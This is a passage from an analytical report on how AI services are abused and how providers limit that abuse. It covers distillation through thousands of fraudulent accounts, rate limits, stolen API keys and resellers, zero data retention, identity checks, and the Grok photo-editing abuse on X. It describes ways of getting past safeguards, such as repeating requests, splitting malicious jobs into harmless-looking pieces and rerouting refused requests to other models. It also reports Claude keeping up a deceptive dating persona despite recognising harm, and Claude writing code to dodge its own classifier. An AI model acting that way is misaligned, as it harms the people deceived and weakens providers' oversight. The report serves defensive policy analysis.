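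A delayed answer also gives the provider time to screen requests for misuse. In a live chat, a classifier has to decide quickly because the user is waiting. With a batch, the provider has the whole file before answering, so it could compare the requests with one another, run a slower check or ask a person to look. Ten thousand variations on one request are much easier to notice in a single file than across a month of separate conversations. OpenAI's and Anthropic's guides describe a discount in exchange for slower answers and mention no extra screening for misuse. Anthropic stores batched requests and answers for up to 29 days because delayed processing requires storage, but customers can delete a batch as soon as it finishes.

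No public misuse report appears to describe abuse through a batch endpoint. This is weak evidence that abusers avoid batches, because companies usually describe the accounts and prompts in a campaign but not which endpoint the abusers used. Distillation is the most likely use of batches for abuse, since a company collecting training data can wait a day for it, while a scammer in the middle of a conversation needs a reply quickly.

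### Many answers or one

Spam, fake personas and distillation are all more effective at higher volume. A spammer who can write to twice as many people may find twice as many victims, and a company that collects twice as many of a model's answers has twice as much training data.

More output doesn't always do more harm, though. OpenAI describes a propaganda network, similar to earlier ones from China, that posted persistently on several platforms but got little or no engagement, and often the only replies came from its own accounts. Fortune (2026) reports a similar result for Russia-linked ChatGPT users who promoted a supposed institute through made-up people. Their individual posts drew few views, although their Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. A higher rate limit would have let these groups produce more posts, but few people were reading the ones they already had.

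Distillation probably has diminishing returns too. Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation substantially improved a model with fewer exchanges than the campaigns it caught had collected. If so, a limit that cut a distiller's data by a third might weaken the resulting model only slightly.

Other harms need only one good answer, such as a working exploit or a wording that gets past a safeguard. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

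1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is 9.5% after 100 attempts, 63% after 1,000 and 99.3% after 5,000. To keep that chance at 1%, a provider would have to stop people after ten attempts. Ordinary API limits are much higher. The lowest standard tier on Anthropic's API allows between 1,000 and 4,000 requests a minute, depending on the model, so 5,000 short attempts would take five minutes at most.

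Repetition does work on real models. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), researchers took 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak, and sampled the model's answer to each many times. Significantly more of the requests eventually produced a harmful answer than a single try would have suggested. The paper also applies the arithmetic to a whole service. If a million requests a day each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the service will produce one such answer a day on average. (The chance of at least one on any given day is 63%.)

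The measured success rate of repeating a request depends heavily on how success is defined. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged requests seemed to work 100% of the time when any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success. The rate fell to 50% when a language model graded the answers, and to about 42% in an informal review by hand. An abuser needs a useful answer, and useful answers are rarer than answers that merely avoid refusal.

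A single value of p is also a simplification, because the probability varies between requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated a separate probability for each request and used the highest ones to forecast behaviour at up to 1,000 times the volume they had tested. Suppose half of all wordings work 0.2% of the time and the other half never work. The average is still 0.1%, but someone who picks one wording and repeats it 5,000 times has a 50% chance of success, rather than the 99.3% that a single p of 0.1% would give. Someone who varies the wording, or learns from each refusal, will do better.

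The formula also assumes that failure has no consequences. If each failed attempt carries a 1% risk of a ban and p = 0.1%, the abuser has only about a 9% chance of succeeding before being banned, however high the rate limit is. A rate limit alone would have to stop people after about 100 attempts to have the same effect. But bans are less effective if the abuser can return with a new account. With ten accounts, used one after another, the chance of at least one success is about 61%.

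### More accounts instead of a higher limit

The supply of accounts matters even more for harms that grow with volume. The most an abuser can send is

**total volume = number of accounts × limit per account**

If a provider halves its per-account rate limit, an abuser who was at the limit can restore the old volume by doubling the number of accounts. The limit holds the abuser back only if new accounts are hard to get or the provider can tell that the accounts belong together.

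The distillation campaigns are the best public test of this. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. The average was about 670 exchanges per account over the whole period.

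By September, Anthropic had attributed over 151 million exchanges from May to July to Alibaba alone, more than nine times the February total for all three companies. For four campaigns, it gave enough detail to estimate how heavily the accounts were used.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million a day | More than 3,500 | About 860 |
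| Zhipu, ten days | About 770,000 | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, ten days | Nearly 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

These per-account averages are far below Anthropic's rate limits, although a few busy accounts may have sent much of the traffic. The campaigns mostly targeted Opus models, and Anthropic now allows 1,000 requests a minute to the Opus 4 models on its lowest standard tier. At that rate, an account could send Alibaba's daily average of 860 requests in under a minute. New accounts may start with lower limits, but it is hard to imagine a practical limit that would have constrained Moonshot's accounts, which averaged six requests a day.

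The monthly spending cap is a tighter constraint. If each exchange cost 4 cents, the price of 2,000 output tokens from Opus 5.5, an account sending 860 a day would reach the lowest tier's $500 cap in about two weeks. A company with thousands of accounts could then switch to another, and Anthropic might already have banned the first. Some of the traffic may not have faced API caps at all. The NSA, CISA and FBI reported in a joint advisory in September 2026 that Chinese AI companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers.

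Accounts don't seem to have been scarce. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. In the February case, a single reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. With a limit of 100 requests a day per account, which would make the API useless to most businesses, that network could still have sent 2 million requests a day.

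A lower rate limit makes each exchange more expensive, because the abuser spreads the cost of an account over fewer of them, but the extra cost is probably small. If an account costs $10 and lasts ten days at 860 exchanges a day, it adds about 0.12 cents to each exchange. Halving the limit would raise that to about 0.23 cents, still much less than the price of the answer. The increase would matter more if accounts cost hundreds of dollars or lasted only an hour.

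Anthropic isn't a neutral source. It competes with the companies it accuses, and it uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on advanced chips, which it has long supported. The US agencies make similar accusations against several of the same companies, and they say the campaigns also used models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. The conclusion about rate limits would hold even if the figures were fairly inaccurate. If Alibaba had used 350 accounts rather than 3,500, each could still have sent its share of the requests in less than ten minutes a day at the current request limit.

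### What reduced the extraction

The best-documented reductions in misuse came from measures other than rate limits. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of over 100,000 prompts that tried to get Google's Gemini model to reveal its full reasoning, probably to copy its reasoning ability in other languages. Google's systems recognised the campaign while it was running and protected the reasoning. The number of prompts alone would hardly have stood out, since a single Anthropic batch can hold 100,000 requests.

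Anthropic has concentrated on making each exchange less useful to a distiller. Claude now gives users a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, and the company has made the full text harder to recover. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026), early evidence suggests that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) describes the reduction as a drop in the number of reasoning tokens extracted.

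This is a large effect from changing what customers receive, but the remainder may still be substantial. A 90% cut to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would leave 15 million, about as many as the three companies in the February case collected in total. Distillers also adapt. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a similar attempt, begun in early July 2026, to extract hidden reasoning. The operators worked only by manipulating their exchanges with the model, and didn't break OpenAI's encryption or reach stored conversations.

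Distillers want the strongest model they can get, but safeguards also influence which one they use. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Zhipu first tried to copy Fable's hacking ability, then gave up because the safeguards spoiled its results. Its staff moved to Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, expressly because they thought those had weaker safeguards.

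### A dating network with 4,700 personas

Anthropic also describes a fraud that depended on volume. A Chinese app studio, which Anthropic labels GTG-15001, used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to pose as many of the people on them. In two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, who had to pay to keep chatting. The studio advertised the apps as fully human. It also recruited real people, roughly one for every three AI personas, to make video calls and follow users on social media so that the service looked authentic.

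On average, each user received at most 94 messages over the two weeks, or about seven a day. The studio couldn't have run these conversations well through a batch endpoint, because even an hour's delay between replies would disrupt the flirting.

The whole network sent about 117 messages a minute. A single account on Anthropic's lowest standard tier could send that many requests, though it would soon reach its $500 spending cap if each message cost more than a fraction of a cent. A single account on the highest tier could probably have handled all the traffic. The studio still used many throwaway accounts from resellers to get around Anthropic's ban on use in China and its rules against this kind of fraud. Rotating accounts also kept a single ban from shutting down the apps.

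Checking messages one at a time wouldn't have worked either, because the instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companionship app, and neither the deception nor the payments were visible in any single exchange. The pattern was clear only to someone who could see the thousands of personas that one customer was running. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the conversations that Anthropic sampled. In a few, it recognised the harm in its reasoning, for instance when a user disclosed a serious illness, but continued anyway.

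Anthropic reports how many people the personas talked to, which shows the scale of the deception, but not how much those people paid, so the financial harm is unclear.

### Limits on linked accounts

Rate limits strict enough to hinder large campaigns would also hinder ordinary customers. In *Guidance request*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer wanted to use Gemini 3.5 Flash to extract the text from 316,000 photographed pages. As a new customer, they could queue only 3 million tokens at a time. If each page took 1,000 tokens, they would have to fill the queue more than 100 times. They asked whether Google could raise the limit early for a one-time job with a clear end.

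For this customer, the usual remedy is to spend $100 and wait three days, a fairly small burden. A well-funded distiller can do the same. The waiting period is more useful against people who need a new account every few days, because each new account starts again at the lowest limit. That is a good reason to keep limits low for new accounts and raise them as an account builds a record, as Google and Anthropic both do. This doesn't help against accounts stolen from established businesses.

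Providers could instead apply one limit to a group of linked accounts. Google and Anthropic already do this on a small scale by setting limits for each project and each organisation, respectively, so a customer can't get a higher limit by creating more API keys. Providers could also group accounts that share payment details, send similar requests or become active at the same times. Anthropic found all three signs in the DeepSeek case. If a provider had recognised Alibaba's 3,500 accounts as one customer and allowed that customer 10,000 requests a day, the peak would have fallen by a factor of 300. That limit would still be generous for many small businesses.

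Anthropic says it now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation so that it can act against them together instead of banning each one separately. The US agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions with usage far out of proportion to their price. That should catch distillers who use each account heavily, but it would miss a pool like Moonshot's. The average account in that pool sent six requests a day, so spotting it requires comparing accounts with one another.

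Linking accounts can also penalize honest customers. Two strangers may share an internet address because they work in the same building, or send similar prompts because they bought the same software. The reseller network with 20,000 accounts also mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers, so a shared limit would have slowed both. When the evidence is uncertain, a shared limit is less damaging than a ban, because an honest customer placed in the wrong group would get slower service until they could prove who they were.

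Even a company that perfectly linked related activity on its own service would miss the traffic a distiller sends through other companies. The agencies therefore advise AI companies, cloud platforms and resellers to compare activity with one another. This would make large campaigns harder to hide, but competitors would have to share information about their customers, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

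## What do free tiers, trials and resold accounts change?

Linking accounts matters because abusers can replace the ones they lose, and a free tier makes replacements cheap. Anyone can open a free account to find out what the model refuses. The provider also learns less about free users. A card payment supplies a name, a billing address and a card number that may match other accounts, while a free sign-up may leave only an email address, a phone number and an IP address, all of which people can buy in bulk. An abuser banned from a free account loses no prepaid credit and no payment history that would unlock higher limits.

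Suppose, for illustration, that a paid account costs $20, a free account requires only a 20-cent disposable phone number, and the provider bans each account after 50 harmful requests. Replacing banned accounts then costs the abuser 40 cents per request on the paid tier and 0.4 cents on the free tier. Even if the provider banned every free account after one harmful request, the abuser would pay only 20 cents per request, half the paid rate.

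Free accounts usually have weaker models and lower limits, so each request may be less useful to an abuser. A trial is more attractive in this respect because it gives temporary access to the full paid product.

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes an Iranian operator who used free accounts across 16 single-person organisations to develop malware and phishing pages aimed at people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the operator split the work into small, harmless-looking jobs. Free accounts make it cheaper to spread such jobs across several accounts, which the provider then has to link before it can see the whole project. Anthropic doesn't say how many people the tools reached.

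An operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts while producing at least 1,500 fake headlines and 300 fake news stories. The operator's program requested 15 headlines and three stories at a time, so the known output took about 100 runs, or three or four per account. Anthropic says the operator wanted to avoid both usage limits and detection. A single paid account could have handled this volume, so detection was probably the bigger concern.

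### Trials and middleware

Google Threat Intelligence Group found in May 2026 that state-sponsored and criminal groups were trying to get anonymous access to premium AI accounts on a large scale. They cycled through trial accounts and used middleware (software between the user and the AI service), which can hide who is sending each request.

One group linked to China tried to use a public program that registers premium accounts and immediately cancels them. The program is supposed to handle the whole sign-up, including the CAPTCHA and the code sent by text message. Cancelling early presumably lets the user keep the trial without paying for a subscription. Automatic sign-up also makes bans less of a problem, since the user can register another account.

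Another China-linked group, which has targeted governments mainly in South and Southeast Asia, used software that pools Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts and shares their cost, so no single company sees all the activity. Other tools make each account appear to come from a different browser and computer, or let one person manage hundreds of accounts from a dashboard. Some of this software also has ordinary uses, such as letting a developer switch between models.

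Google's report doesn't count the accounts involved or estimate what share of abusers rely on trials. It is good evidence that well-resourced groups are interested in trials, but not that they get most of their access that way. The groups wanted premium accounts, so an ordinary free tier may not have been enough for them.

Some malware lets its operators replace the AI account it uses. Google reported on an Android program that sends a description of the victim's screen to a small Gemini model, which decides where to tap. The operators could change the program's Gemini key remotely, so disabling one key wouldn't necessarily have stopped it. Google disabled the assets linked to the operation and found no apps containing the malware in its Play store.

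### Stolen keys and unauthorised resellers

People who don't want to open accounts themselves can steal access or buy it.

| Route | Who pays the provider | Whose name the provider sees | Main way to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake sign-up | Nobody during a trial, or the owner of a stolen card | An invented person | Check identities and link accounts |
| Stolen key or login | The customer who lost it | That customer | Notice the change in use and cancel the key |
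| Unauthorised reseller | The reseller, or the victims who supply its accounts | The reseller's fake or stolen identities | Trace the pool and ban it |

An API key works for anyone who has it. Customers often leave keys by mistake in public code, mobile apps or websites, and criminals search these places constantly. Anthropic says criminals can sell a stolen key or use it for computing at someone else's expense, and that the key hides them because their activity appears under the owner's name. Brokers pass many of the keys to resellers, who use each one until it runs out and then switch to the next.

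In spring 2026, a French-speaking, politically motivated hacker used stolen keys for an entire month-long campaign against European political parties, media, think tanks and their software suppliers. The hacker's software tested which keys worked and rotated among them, so its requests blended in with those of the real owners. The hacker got inside at least 14 of the 42 organisations on the target list. In one theft, the hacker took about 140,000 records, which included people's political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns. The hacker also set up a site where visitors could search for members of the targeted movement by name.

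Other attackers stole keys even though they already had access to AI. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment not to publish it, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. A Russian-speaking criminal broke into an AI vendor's testing system, took its keys for several providers and automatically switched the attacks to those keys. The same criminal then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, and more than a dozen approaches failed.

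The trade in stolen keys is older than these cases. Microsoft discovered in late July 2024 that somebody was using its customers' keys to generate illicit content, and it sued ten unidentified people that December, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) says that some members of the group, which the company calls Storm-2139, wrote tools for getting past the safeguards, while others adapted the tools and sold them, often at several levels of service. The group's customers made sexual images, many of celebrities who hadn't consented.

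A court let Microsoft seize a website that the group depended on. Members then blamed one another, and some posted personal information about Microsoft's lawyers. An email to those lawyers claimed that one of the services selling access had more than 3,500 users. Microsoft says that the seizure disrupted the network and deterred its members, and the panic in the group's channels partly supports this. But Microsoft gives no figures for illicit use before and after the seizure, and members who stopped using one website could have moved to another.

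Some resellers also cheat their customers. One group in Anthropic's report sold cheap access to Claude but supplied a different model. Its software also stole buyers' Anthropic logins to sell to other resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 endpoints at three unauthorised resellers with a method that tries to identify a model from its answers, and eleven failed. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. The identification method is probabilistic, and the results may not apply to other resellers. Still, some abusers who think they have bought a leading model probably have a weaker one, which limits the harm they can do with it.

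### Does free access matter to serious abusers?

Closing the free tier would have made no difference to the hacktivist. Someone who can collect keys stolen from established businesses has little reason to use a free tier, because those keys can come with higher limits and better models, and their owners have already passed any identity check.

Free access matters more to people who have neither the money to buy access nor the skill to steal it. It also lets people experiment before they commit to anything, and it may help those who can't easily pay an American company, such as the operator in Iran. If free accounts disappeared, some of these people would turn to resellers. Buying from a reseller takes money but no hacking skill, so the price would still put off some casual abusers.

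How much closing a free tier reduces harm depends on who causes most of it. Suppose 1,000 casual abusers each do $100 of damage a year and ten serious groups each do $1 million. Nobody has measured how much closing the free tier would reduce either group's abuse, but if it stopped 80% of the casual abusers and prevented 2% of the serious groups' damage, about 97% of the total damage would remain. Most of the reduction would come from the serious groups, so even slightly inconveniencing them could matter more than stopping hundreds of casual abusers.

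In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reaches a similar view of controls on the use of AI models in general. The basic technology for 15 of 20 kinds of control is already in commercial use, but Ansari considers them ready only against users of low to medium ability, and only if the company running the model cooperates. None is adequate when a state-level actor runs the model. These are expert ratings, not measurements of misuse. A second rater checked seven of them and agreed exactly on five.

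### What zero data retention hides

The customers who most want zero data retention often have the most sensitive records. Microsoft notes that some businesses handle highly confidential data, or don't have the right to let Microsoft store their data and have people review it. A law firm, for instance, may have promised its clients that no outsider will read their documents.

OpenAI makes customers with zero data retention responsible for ensuring that their own users follow its rules. That works for a hospital that knows its staff, but less well for a customer that resells access to strangers.

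When a provider doesn't store conversations, classifiers can still block a harmful request as it arrives, but the provider can't compare it with earlier ones. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that this can hide some serious risks. Investigators who later get a tip about an account can't read its conversations either, though billing records would still show how much the customer used.

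OpenAI's proposed remedy, Private Safety Processing, looks for patterns across related interactions and sends the company a narrow safety signal without the content, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI was still testing the system with early customers in August, so it was too soon to judge how much misuse it catches. Anthropic had instead required data retention for Fable and Mythos, but loosened that rule within three months.

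### A research platform that returned within days

In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed biological research could have led to better medicine or to something dangerous, and the applicants planned to do it at a military institute. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm.

Investigators found that the request would normally have gone through an AI platform serving dozens of life scientists at civilian and military institutions in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. The platform routed their traffic through the United States to get around the regional block, and used a zero-retention service that hid the content. Its developers also used Claude for their own work, outside that service, through resellers and fake accounts. To keep their customers happy, they had built a fallback that sent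 a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse.

Anthropic banned all the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks and warned the other AI companies and governments concerned. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks, the developers were using consumer subscriptions under new identities, and the scientists were still reaching Claude through companies with zero retention.

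The developers then changed the platform so that it sent biology requests straight to more permissive models. They also wrote an automated test that failed if a forbidden request reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the developers presented the task as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals.

The ban caused a delay of only a few days, but the classifier had a more lasting effect because the developers rebuilt their product to avoid it. How much harm the classifier prevented depends on how useful the competitor's model was for the same requests. The research also continued, and Claude still helped edit some of the results.

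Anthropic probably learned so much because the developers did their own work outside the zero-retention service, where investigators could read far more of it. The company now says that safe access to advanced biology will require knowing who the user is and retaining some data, in addition to classifiers.

In a separate case from the same month, a scientist in an unsupported region exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The regional block failed, but classifiers on stronger models kept the sensitive work on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic judges that this limited the help to mainly clerical tasks. Even when account controls fail, a provider can reduce what someone gains by evading them if it puts the strictest safeguards on its most capable models.

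### Linking accounts and checking identities

Providers can find related accounts by looking for shared infrastructure. Anthropic traced one account to internet relays it had already seen in a banned account farm. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. In another case, Anthropic connected nine accounts to a group of Russian freelancers building software for military drones. Eight of the accounts had done only ordinary work, so Anthropic would probably have cleared them if it had checked each account separately.

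Linking accounts doesn't stop the operator from opening new ones, as the research platform's quick return shows. Bans can also cut off a customer whose key was stolen. Microsoft usually gives customers a chance to explain or fix the problem before suspending service, except when the abuse is severe or keeps happening. This protects theft victims but may also give abusers more time.

Identity checks make it harder to open a new account after a ban. Anthropic can require a check when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. It accepts only an original, physical government ID and may also ask for a live selfie. This should stop someone who opens accounts with random email addresses, unless they can steal documents or recruit real people to take the check.

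The Russian-speaking group that stole keys from the AI vendor also created accounts in bulk, getting through automated identity checks at financial exchanges and online marketplaces. In a related scheme, it sent people to fake verification pages that passed their details to the real service. The victims completed a genuine check, and the criminals took over the verified session. Anthropic doesn't report that this worked against an AI company, but the method wouldn't need much adaptation.

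An identity check at sign-up can't stop someone from later using a verified customer's login. OpenAI has tried to close this gap in its trusted access programme for cybersecurity. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individual members have had to sign in with a hardware-backed passkey, a login credential tied to a physical device, since 1 September 2026. Members who don't comply keep ChatGPT but lose the programme's extra abilities. A passkey makes a stolen password much less useful, but it wouldn't by itself protect an API key left in public code.

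The checks also burden legitimate users. Anthropic accepts only original, physical documents, which rules out mobile driving licences and scans, and users may need a phone with a camera. Persona, an outside company, holds the ID images, which Anthropic can consult but says it doesn't copy or use for training. This limits copies, but people still have to trust another company with their documents. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* reports that privacy advocates worry about AI platforms requiring identity data from millions of people for access. Conversations with a chatbot can include medical or political matters, so linking them to a passport may discourage people who have done nothing wrong.

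### The cost of regional restrictions

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all restrict access from some countries, so abusers there need a VPN, a foreign phone number or a reseller. The Iranian propaganda groups in Anthropic's report used VPNs and foreign numbers, and the research platform had its own route through the United States. Location blocking seems to be a weak barrier to organised groups, although we can't tell from the reports how many less determined people gave up.

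Restricting access also excludes many legitimate users. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Zhang and colleagues identified 17 unauthorised services used in 187 academic papers. Most of the papers' authors worked in places, such as China, where the official services are restricted. Of 92 projects from two leading conferences that used language models through an API, 21 used at least one of these unauthorised services.

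Those researchers risk publishing results from the wrong model. Individuals with no transparent identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four services have since closed. The researchers' money also supports a market that abusers use, and their ordinary requests make the abusers' traffic harder to pick out. Official access can be too expensive for a student or an independent researcher even in a country where it is legal, so closing free tiers to stop misuse would probably send some of these people to resellers too.

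### Trusted access and who gets left out

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) sets out how trusted access could work for cyber defenders. Applicants would explain who they are and, for higher levels of access, what they plan to do. The developer or a third party would then check the organisation's legal status and security, and might investigate the staff who would use the model. For the riskiest models, the developer could allow access only from secured terminals in controlled facilities.

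OpenAI uses a broader version for cybersecurity. In April 2026 it planned to extend its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). SecurityBrief reports that OpenAI wants to base access on verification and signs of trust, and doesn't think it practical or appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. Its biology rules are stricter. Applicants must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and OpenAI expects the research to fit the institution's mission.

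The evidence so far is encouraging but limited. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are open only to vetted users. The criminal who wanted an unreleased Claude model could steal ordinary keys but couldn't get access to that model. However, few people have access to these models. Several groups have also already tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, outside evaluators and members of trusted access programmes, so every approved organisation is a possible way in.

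People without a recognised employer have the hardest time qualifying. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* accepts only selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI admits that its standard safeguards make beneficial work considerably harder for some researchers. A well-funded university can supply the paperwork and sign the contract, but an independent scientist or a small laboratory in a poorer country may have no way to prove an equally good reason for using the model.

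## Which abuses depend on the product and hardly on the model's ability?

Vetting users makes sense when the danger comes from what a model can do. But some abusers want other things from an AI service, such as an audience, a trusted web address or a place to leave messages, and a weaker model might serve them almost as well. These cases best support the claim that capability hardly matters.

One way to test it is to swap the model and then the product. If H(m, p) is the harm people do with model m in product p, then

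**harm that depends on the model = H(m, p) − H(m′, p)**

**harm that depends on the product = H(m, p) − H(m, p′)**

where m′ is a weaker model and p′ is the same service with a different design. The two amounts needn't add up to the total, because an abuse may require both a capable model and a careless product. The answer also depends on the replacements, since a slightly weaker model is a milder test than one from 2020. Nobody seems to have run both swaps on a real case, so the results rest partly on judgement.

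### Editing strangers' photos on X

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on X, the social network xAI also owned. In late 2025, users could reply to someone's photo, tag Grok and ask for a change, and Grok would post the altered picture in the same thread. Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* dates the photo-editing feature to 29 December. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief from the European nonprofit AI Forensics, reports that requests to undress people had already been growing that month. Plain requests worked, so users didn't need to trick the system.

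*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies, and 97.5% of those came from someone other than the author of the original post. At least a quarter of the mentions asked for an image. In a separate sample of 20,000 images, only 6% showed public figures, so most of the people pictured were probably ordinary users or minor influencers.

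*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) gives two estimates of the total number of sexualised images, one by the New York Times and one by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online abuse.

| | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Random sample of 20,000, from 29 December to about 8 January |
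| Method | One AI model looked for women and another for sexual content; people checked a selection | AI-assisted sorting, then extrapolation |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children |
| Share | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million of 4.4 million | 3 million of 4.6 million |

CCDH's definition includes swimwear and underwear, and neither group could establish consent for each image. Some users may have edited photos of themselves or requested images of invented people, so the totals are not counts of victims. CCDH also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, which it scaled up to about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds uncertainty. Even the lowest of these figures would mean abuse on a very large scale.

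Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, about 14 times as many. Conger and colleagues attribute the jump to Musk, who shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December, and they mention no new model. The editing feature was only two days old at the time, so its effect is hard to separate from that of Musk's publicity. Either way, attempts rose sharply without any sign that Grok had become better at the task.

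### What happened when X changed the feature

X restricted image creation through Grok's account to paying users on 8 or 9 January (the sources differ by a day). Conger and colleagues say this significantly reduced the number of images, but they give no total to compare with the 4.4 million. On 14 January X announced that nobody could use the account to put real people in revealing clothes. One part of the announcement, quoted by Matthews (2026), applied only in places where such images are illegal, and journalists at The Verge could still make such images the next day.

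The AI Forensics figures allow a rough estimate of the combined effect. Verified users made 22% of the images before the paid limit and virtually all of them afterwards. If they had kept making images at the same rate, the total would have fallen by 78%. The share of images showing people in minimal clothing also fell, from about half to below 10% by 13 or 14 January. Together, these changes would have cut the number of images showing people in minimal clothing by about 96%. The true reduction was probably smaller, because some people may have subscribed to continue making images.

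AI Forensics takes the falling share as a sign of new safeguards. The paid limit may also have contributed, if the users who remained wanted different pictures. The decline seems to have lasted for some months, at least on X. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, drawing on WIRED's reporting, describes a noticeable drop in such images there "in recent months". But the safeguards remained patchy. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok made sexualised images even after users said the people shown had not consented.

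### A weaker Grok or a different X?

xAI's standalone Grok app and website are the closest comparison. They produced more explicit material than the account on X, including full nudity, and the January restrictions didn't cover them. But they didn't post each result under the victim's own photo, where the victim's followers could see it. That makes the product on X look responsible for much of the public humiliation. It doesn't show that people made fewer images in private, because outsiders can't count those. The Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove child abuse imagery, found that people had used the app to sexualise children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*.

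People could make fake sexual images of real people well before the Grok surge, but they had to find a specialist tool or forum. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest such forums, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. The New York Times's estimate for nine days on X is about 40 times the forum's video count. A forum video usually took more work and was more explicit than an edited photo, so the ratio compares scale, not total harm.

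A somewhat weaker image model would probably have caused most of the same damage on X, as long as it could follow a short request and keep the person's face recognisable. Beyond that, extra realism adds little to the victim's humiliation when their friends can all see the picture.

Changing the product would have made a larger difference. X could have stopped users from editing other people's photos without permission, kept the results private or filtered the requests from the start. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites reports that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. The January restrictions are fairly good evidence that such changes work, although xAI may have altered the model at the same time. These product changes would not have removed the problem from X entirely. *Sexualized images on X* (Marsh) argues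 that non-consensual AI images on the platform go well beyond Grok.

### Regulators and the sharing button

In Britain, the legal treatment of an image can depend on a product feature. Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, said in February that it could investigate the sharing of these images on X but not their creation in the standalone Grok. The Online Safety Act generally covers an AI image only if users can share it with one another or find it through a search, though separate age-check rules apply to pornography. On 6 February, another law closed part of this gap by making it a crime to create, or ask someone to create, an intimate image of an adult without consent. Unlike Ofcom's rules, which apply to the company, that law applies to the person who makes the request.

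Ofcom opened its investigation of X on 12 January. As of 14 October, it had narrowed the case to illegal content and made no finding, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Jess Asato, a member of Parliament, has separately asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok, according to Stanciuc's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (2026).

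The European Commission's investigation began on 26 January and was also undecided in early December, when an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new rule more than it needed to enforce existing ones. EU law already required X to assess the risks of its service, but X did not assess Grok in any of its three annual reports. The omission matters because a review of the image model alone could have missed the main danger, which was the model's connection to a network with hundreds of millions of users.

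### AI services as criminal infrastructure

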